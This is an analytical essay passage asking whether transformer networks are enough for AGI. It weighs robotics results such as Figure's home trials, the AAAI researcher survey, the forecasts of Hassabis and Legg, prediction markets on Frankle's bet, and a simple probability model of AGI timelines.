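The most informative result came in September from Figure's Helix 2.5. Figure rented 30 homes that the robots had never entered and had them tidy a living room, fold towels and make a bed. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* explains that the scoring gave no partial credit. The robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, for example, and a single safety intervention counted as failure. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that the robots succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%.

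Competitors dispute that this is real generalisation, according to the headline of 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). Their objection is fair if generalisation means learning new chores, since Figure had already trained the robots on these three chores in other places. But the rooms, toys and towels were new to the robots.

How much of this runs on transformers? Companies have disclosed less about their newest systems than about older ones:

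| System | Transformer parts | Other or unclear parts |
|---|---|---|
| Helix (2025) | Controller, and presumably the planner | Convolutional network for the controller's vision |
| π0.6 | Vision-language model and action expert | Low-level motor control |
| RoboEgo | Core network and image encoder | Sound codec, small decoders |
| DyaPlex | Speech and movement halves | Component that turns movement into tokens |
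| Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 | Core, based on Google's Gemma models | Details of the action output |
| Helix 2.5, GEN-1.5 | Unclear | Unclear |

### Too little data or the wrong design?

Critics who say transformers can't sense and act at once seem to be wrong on that narrow question. The π models and the original Helix control robots this way, taking in images and joint positions while sending out movements.

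The other reading is that something must be missing, because a system that fails at 44% of simple chores is far behind most adults. In *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, Salvador (2026) also sees a substantial gap between such results and dependable housework. Training can also involve far more practice than a child gets. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* describes training on 270,000 hours of people and robots handling objects, about 17 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake.

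Figure's experiment gives the best evidence on which explanation is right. It compared two models with the same architecture, training settings and examples of the three chores. The one that had also learned from a large collection of recordings of human behaviour succeeded 56% of the time, and the other 9%, so data alone made a difference of 47 percentage points. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of Figure's data, because the weaker model started from random parameters, without the usual training on web images and text. Still, the result is strong evidence that a robot can fail badly for reasons unrelated to its model's architecture.

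A plateau in performance can also be mistaken for a limit of the network. When Physical Intelligence trained robots to sort eggs by colour, adding robot data to pretraining stopped helping after about 60% of the dataset. Once the team included videos of people in the later training, performance kept improving.

Generalist goes further and declares that robotics is "no longer limited by data". Its own results don't support that. It fits the error in predicting movements with

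L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

where D is the amount of pretraining data and D_c and α are constants for each task. Every doubling of the data divides the error by 2^α, so more data should still help. The formula also has no floor, unlike the Chinchilla law, and would predict perfect accuracy with unlimited data. That can't be quite right, because people do the same task in different ways.

Besides data, a robot's performance depends on its model and its hardware. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) reports that more training data for each task raised the new model's success on an unfamiliar type of arm from 6.7% to 53.3%, but raised the previous version's only from 0% to 6.7%. Google DeepMind doesn't say whether better pretraining or a better design caused the larger gain, but both versions are VLAs. Some of the remaining weakness is in the hardware. Helix 02 could pick out single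 pills only on a robot with touch sensors and cameras in its palms.

The best argument for a new design is that robots may need large networks for quick reactions, but large networks are slow. Generalist's models with 1 billion parameters stopped improving as the data grew, while those with 6 and 7 billion kept improving, which suggests that physical skill needs large networks. Yet Helix's fast controller has only 80 million parameters. If quick reactions need as much knowledge as slow ones, dividing the work between a large planner and a small controller will eventually limit what robots can do.

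That limit doesn't seem urgent. People take roughly 0.2 seconds to react to something they see, and a π model that computed its blocks back to back would take at most about 0.24 seconds to react. A much larger model would be slower on today's hardware, which is also why larger voice models can't run live.

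## What do researchers and forecasters expect?

Most AI researchers who took part in the best-known survey on scaling doubted that it would lead to AGI, but the survey had no question about transformers. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published the results in March 2025. Of the 475 participants, 67% were mainly from universities and 19% from corporate research. About a fifth were students. On the question about AGI, 76% considered "scaling up current AI approaches" "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed (AAAI, 2025).

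The 76% probably covers only some of the 475 participants, because they chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning, and 31% chose embodied AI, the study of robots and other systems with bodies. If a similar share chose the AGI questions, the figure describes roughly 150 to 260 people who were interested enough in AGI to pick it.

### What the survey can't tell us

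Respondents who answered "unlikely" rejected the idea that today's methods need only more scale. They might have wanted a different training objective, learning after release, explicit symbols or a new core network, and only a new core network would clearly replace the transformer. Anyone who thought the transformer had to be replaced should also have answered "unlikely", so at most about 76% held that view, and the real share could be much lower.

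Francesca Rossi, who led the report as AAAI's president, favours combining neural networks with structured reasoning. In *Beyond big models*, Brodsky quotes her complaint that models could solve olympiad problems and still fail at simple arithmetic. Many participants agreed with her. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% estimated that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic.

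That estimate looks doubtful now. Genewein and colleagues list some of what AI has done since, including a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. As far as outsiders know, language models did most of this work. Defenders of the estimate could reply that the models write code and use proof checkers, which are symbolic tools. But the survey asked about techniques for building AI, and few people in early 2025 would have taken that to include tools that a language model chooses to use.

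The 76% figure is harder to judge. Much of the progress since then came from reinforcement learning and better software, so sceptics can argue that scale alone wasn't enough. But the first reasoning models were already out when the report appeared, and it's unclear whether participants counted them as a "current approach".

No newer survey seems to repeat the question. The follow-up in AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) was a video discussion among people who worked on the report.

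There is even less evidence on the other claim, that AGI needs live senses. Of those who answered the questions on embodied AI, 75% agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research. This does not mean they think AGI requires it, and people who chose to answer those questions were probably already favorable to robotics. The report's chapter on embodied AI describes a body as a sufficient but not strictly necessary basis for learning about cause and effect. No survey or forecasting question seems to cover whether an AGI must perceive and act at the same time.

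### Hassabis and Legg

In a podcast interview this year, Demis Hassabis gave roughly even odds that one or two big ideas are still missing, according to the publication Transformer. Then in October he said he expected AGI within two to three years, around 2028 or 2029, which sounds inconsistent with his earlier statement. Kanchwala reports that earlier in 2026 Hassabis's estimate was three to five years, but other outlets give different figures, so it isn't clear how much his forecast has changed.

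The two statements are compatible if the missing ideas might arrive quickly. Hassabis runs his laboratory on that assumption. *AGI, ASI, A*I* quotes him as dividing DeepMind's effort equally between scaling and innovation, and betting that AGI will need both. The same post notes that reasoning models and tool use both arrived after some people had begun asking whether anything more was needed.

His 50% includes big ideas that would keep the transformer as well as ones that would replace it. Reasoning models, for example, were a big idea by most people's standards, but they left the core network unchanged. His probability that a new core network is needed is presumably lower, but he doesn't seem to have given one.

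Shane Legg forecasts the arrival of "minimal AGI", which only has to do the cognitive tasks that people typically can. In September he still gave it a 50% chance by 2028, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. He also rejected Greg Brockman's and Jensen Huang's announcements that AGI had arrived, and doubted that GPT-6 Astra met even OpenAI's own definition. On 25 November he raised his estimate for minimal AGI before 2028 to over 50%, provisionally 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

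From that date, "before 2028" leaves 13 months. To meet that deadline with a new core network, a company would have to find the design, show that it works at small scale, train a very large model on it and then spend months on reinforcement learning. This isn't impossible, especially if a laboratory already has an unannounced design. But Legg presumably assigns most of his 65% to systems close to today's.

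Legg's date is earlier than Hassabis's, but he isn't necessarily more optimistic, because Hassabis requires the full range of human cognitive abilities. A system that handles live perception clumsily might meet Legg's definition in 2027 but still not meet Hassabis's in 2029.

### Evolutions and paradigm shifts

Legg also co-authored *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein et al.), which agrees with the majority in the AAAI survey. The paper describes the current paradigm as pretraining large transformers on human data, fine-tuning them, freezing their parameters, and then adding reasoning, retrieval and tools. It reports a "relatively broad consensus" that this won't reach human-level AGI. Someone can therefore doubt that current methods are enough and still expect AGI soon, so the survey result is weaker evidence for a long wait than people often assume.

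Genewein and colleagues think the missing ingredients include much longer memory, learning after release and better decisions in interactive environments. They call these "evolutions" of the paradigm because many researchers are already working on them with leading models, and they expect AGI to need some of them. They reserve "paradigm shift" for something like a completely new architecture or optimisation procedure, and expect one mainly if the evolutions reach a limit.

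Whether AGI needs a paradigm shift is a separate question from whether it needs a replacement for the transformer. Genewein and colleagues discuss Mamba, which replaces attention with a fixed-size memory, among the evolutions. But they include pretraining by reinforcement learning, which could leave the network unchanged, among the possible paradigm shifts. Someone could therefore be right that AGI won't need a paradigm shift but wrong that it will use transformers.

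They think the present paradigm might evolve fairly smoothly into AGI, more by adding components than by replacing them. They worry most about problems that would undermine training on large collections of existing data. One such problem can arise when a model learns to act by imitating others. Suppose a model learns from records of doctors who prescribed an antibiotic after seeing a test result, but the records omit the result. The model correctly learns that patients who got the antibiotic usually had an infection. Later it prescribes the antibiotic on a guess, then treats its own prescription as evidence that the patient is infected.

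More records of the same kind won't fix this, no matter how large the model is. The model has to learn the difference between seeing an action and choosing one, for instance by acting and observing the consequences. That requires different training, but the model could still be a transformer.

Genewein and colleagues say that predicting true paradigm shifts is nearly impossible, whereas they can at least extrapolate scaling. They multiply three yearly growth rates, for computing power per dollar (1.5), spending on hardware (2.5) and the efficiency of algorithms (3):

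1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

One estimate, rounded down, is that "effective compute" increases tenfold per year. Forecasters who rely on what can be measured will naturally give scaling more attention, but that isn't a reason to think scaling is more likely to work. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 19 November 2026) describes four routes from AGI to superintelligence: scaling, paradigm shifts, better coordination among agents, and AI that improves itself.

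### A bet on attention

Jonathan Frankle has publicly bet Sasha Rush, a fellow researcher, that the transformer will keep its lead. Frankle wins if a "Transformer-like model" still has the best results on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027, according to *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money prediction market on Manifold that copies the bet.

With less than four weeks to go, Frankle will almost certainly win. Nobody outside the leading companies knows exactly how their networks are designed, but none of their best models is known to have dropped attention. Even Kimi K3, probably the strongest model with a published hybrid design, keeps full attention in some layers, and it trailed the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI when it came out.

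Forecasters have leaned the same way. The Manifold market has stood at 64%. In early 2025, the 16 people who had answered a similar question on the forecasting site Metaculus gave a combined estimate of 90%. Part of the uncertainty is about the question's wording. Manifold's traders wanted to know how the bet would treat a hybrid like Jamba, which consists mostly of Mamba layers.

If a hybrid like Kimi K3 were the best model on 1 January, Rush and Frankle could both claim to have won, because the terms set no threshold for how much ordinary attention a model must keep. Rush could point to the layers that replaced it, and Frankle to the layers that kept it.

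Other markets have tried to be more precise. Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* counts a model as a transformer if attention layers, including linear attention, pass most of the information between tokens. Under this rule Kimi K3 is a transformer, and so would be a model that used only linear attention. Jamba probably isn't one, although researchers have shown that some newer versions of Mamba can be written as a form of linear attention. In Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?*, the organiser promised to use judgement and to rule for transformers if it was too close to call, but traders still had to ask whether Mamba counted.

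The market on the first AGI comes closest to the question of whether transformers are enough. Traders have put the chance that it will use a transformer at 51% and at 44% at different times, so they are about evenly split even under a generous definition. But the market only counts if AGI arrives before 2049. A trader who expects it in 2045 might bet against the transformer only because twenty years is a long time for any design to stay popular. The first AGI could also use a new network because it is cheaper to run, even if a transformer would have worked.

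Frankle's likely win would also be weak evidence about the limits of transformers. One trader bet on them because companies were unlikely to pay for a huge training run on an untested design. Another gave up a bet against them, expecting researchers to work on reinforcement learning instead of looking for new architectures. Both are good reasons to expect the transformer to stay in the lead even if a better network is possible. The bet also covers only language tasks. Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* covers models with several modalities and has stood at 63%, but its organiser will decide which model is best.

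### How much does the answer change the date?

Let q be the probability that AGI needs a new design, A the chance of AGI by a given year if it doesn't, and B the chance if it does. The overall chance is

P = (1 − q) × A + q × B

Suppose A is 60% by the end of 2029 and 90% by the end of 2035, and B is 15% and 50%. These numbers are invented, though someone who broadly shares Hassabis's outlook might choose something similar. With q at 50%, the chance of AGI by the end of 2029 is

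0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.375

or about 38%. Other values of q give:

| Chance that AGI needs a new design | AGI by end of 2029 | AGI by end of 2035 | Year when the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51% | 82% | 2029 |
| 50% | 38% | 70% | 2032 |
| 80% | 24% | 58% | 2034 |

The last column assumes that the chance rises steadily between the two dates. Going from fairly confident in the present design to fairly confident that it will fail halves the chance of AGI by 2029, but delays the date when the chance reaches 50% by only about five years. How much the dispute affects the date depends on the difference between A and B, which is small if a new design would take just a year or two to find and scale up, and large if it would take decades.

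The formula can also be applied to Hassabis's two statements. If "two to three years" means a 50% chance by the end of 2029, and q is 50%, then A and B must average 50%. He could believe, for example, that AGI is 80% likely by then if no big idea is missing and 20% likely if one is. But if he is 70% confident of that date, B must be at least 40%, even if A is 100%. He would then have to believe that, if big ideas are missing, there is at least a 40% chance that someone will find them and build AGI with them by the end of 2029.

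The people who find them may not be people. Genewein and colleagues note that even systems less capable than AGI could speed up the search for a new paradigm, and Transformer mentions similar speculation. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI becomes very good at this kind of research, and that B would then be 40% by 2029 and 80% by 2035. Averaged over both possibilities, B rises from 15% to 27.5% for 2029 and from 50% to 65% for 2035:

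| Chance that AGI needs a new design | By 2029, without AI's help | By 2029, with it | By 2035, without AI's help | By 2035, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51% | 54% | 82% | 85% |
| 50% | 38% | 44% | 70% | 78% |
| 80% | 24% | 34% | 58% | 70% |

The difference between the top and bottom rows shrinks from 27 percentage points to about 20 for 2029, and from 24 to 15 for 2035. The calculation somewhat overstates this effect because it leaves A unchanged, although AI would presumably speed up work on the present design too.

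How much AI could speed up AI research is very uncertain. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models a feedback loop in which better AI accelerates that research. Under its illustrative settings, AGI arrives after about 24 years with no feedback, 21 years with mild feedback and 4.5 years with the strongest. These aren't forecasts of real dates, but they show that knowing AI will help isn't enough to estimate how much sooner AGI would arrive.

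The search for a new core network seems well suited to automation in one respect, because a program can train a small version of each candidate and measure its loss. AI has already found faster ways to multiply matrices, the main operation in these networks. But current models seem poor at judging which research ideas are worth pursuing, and a design that wins at small scale may lose its advantage at a large one. Checking whether the advantage holds requires large training runs, which would slow the search even if AI could propose designs very quickly.
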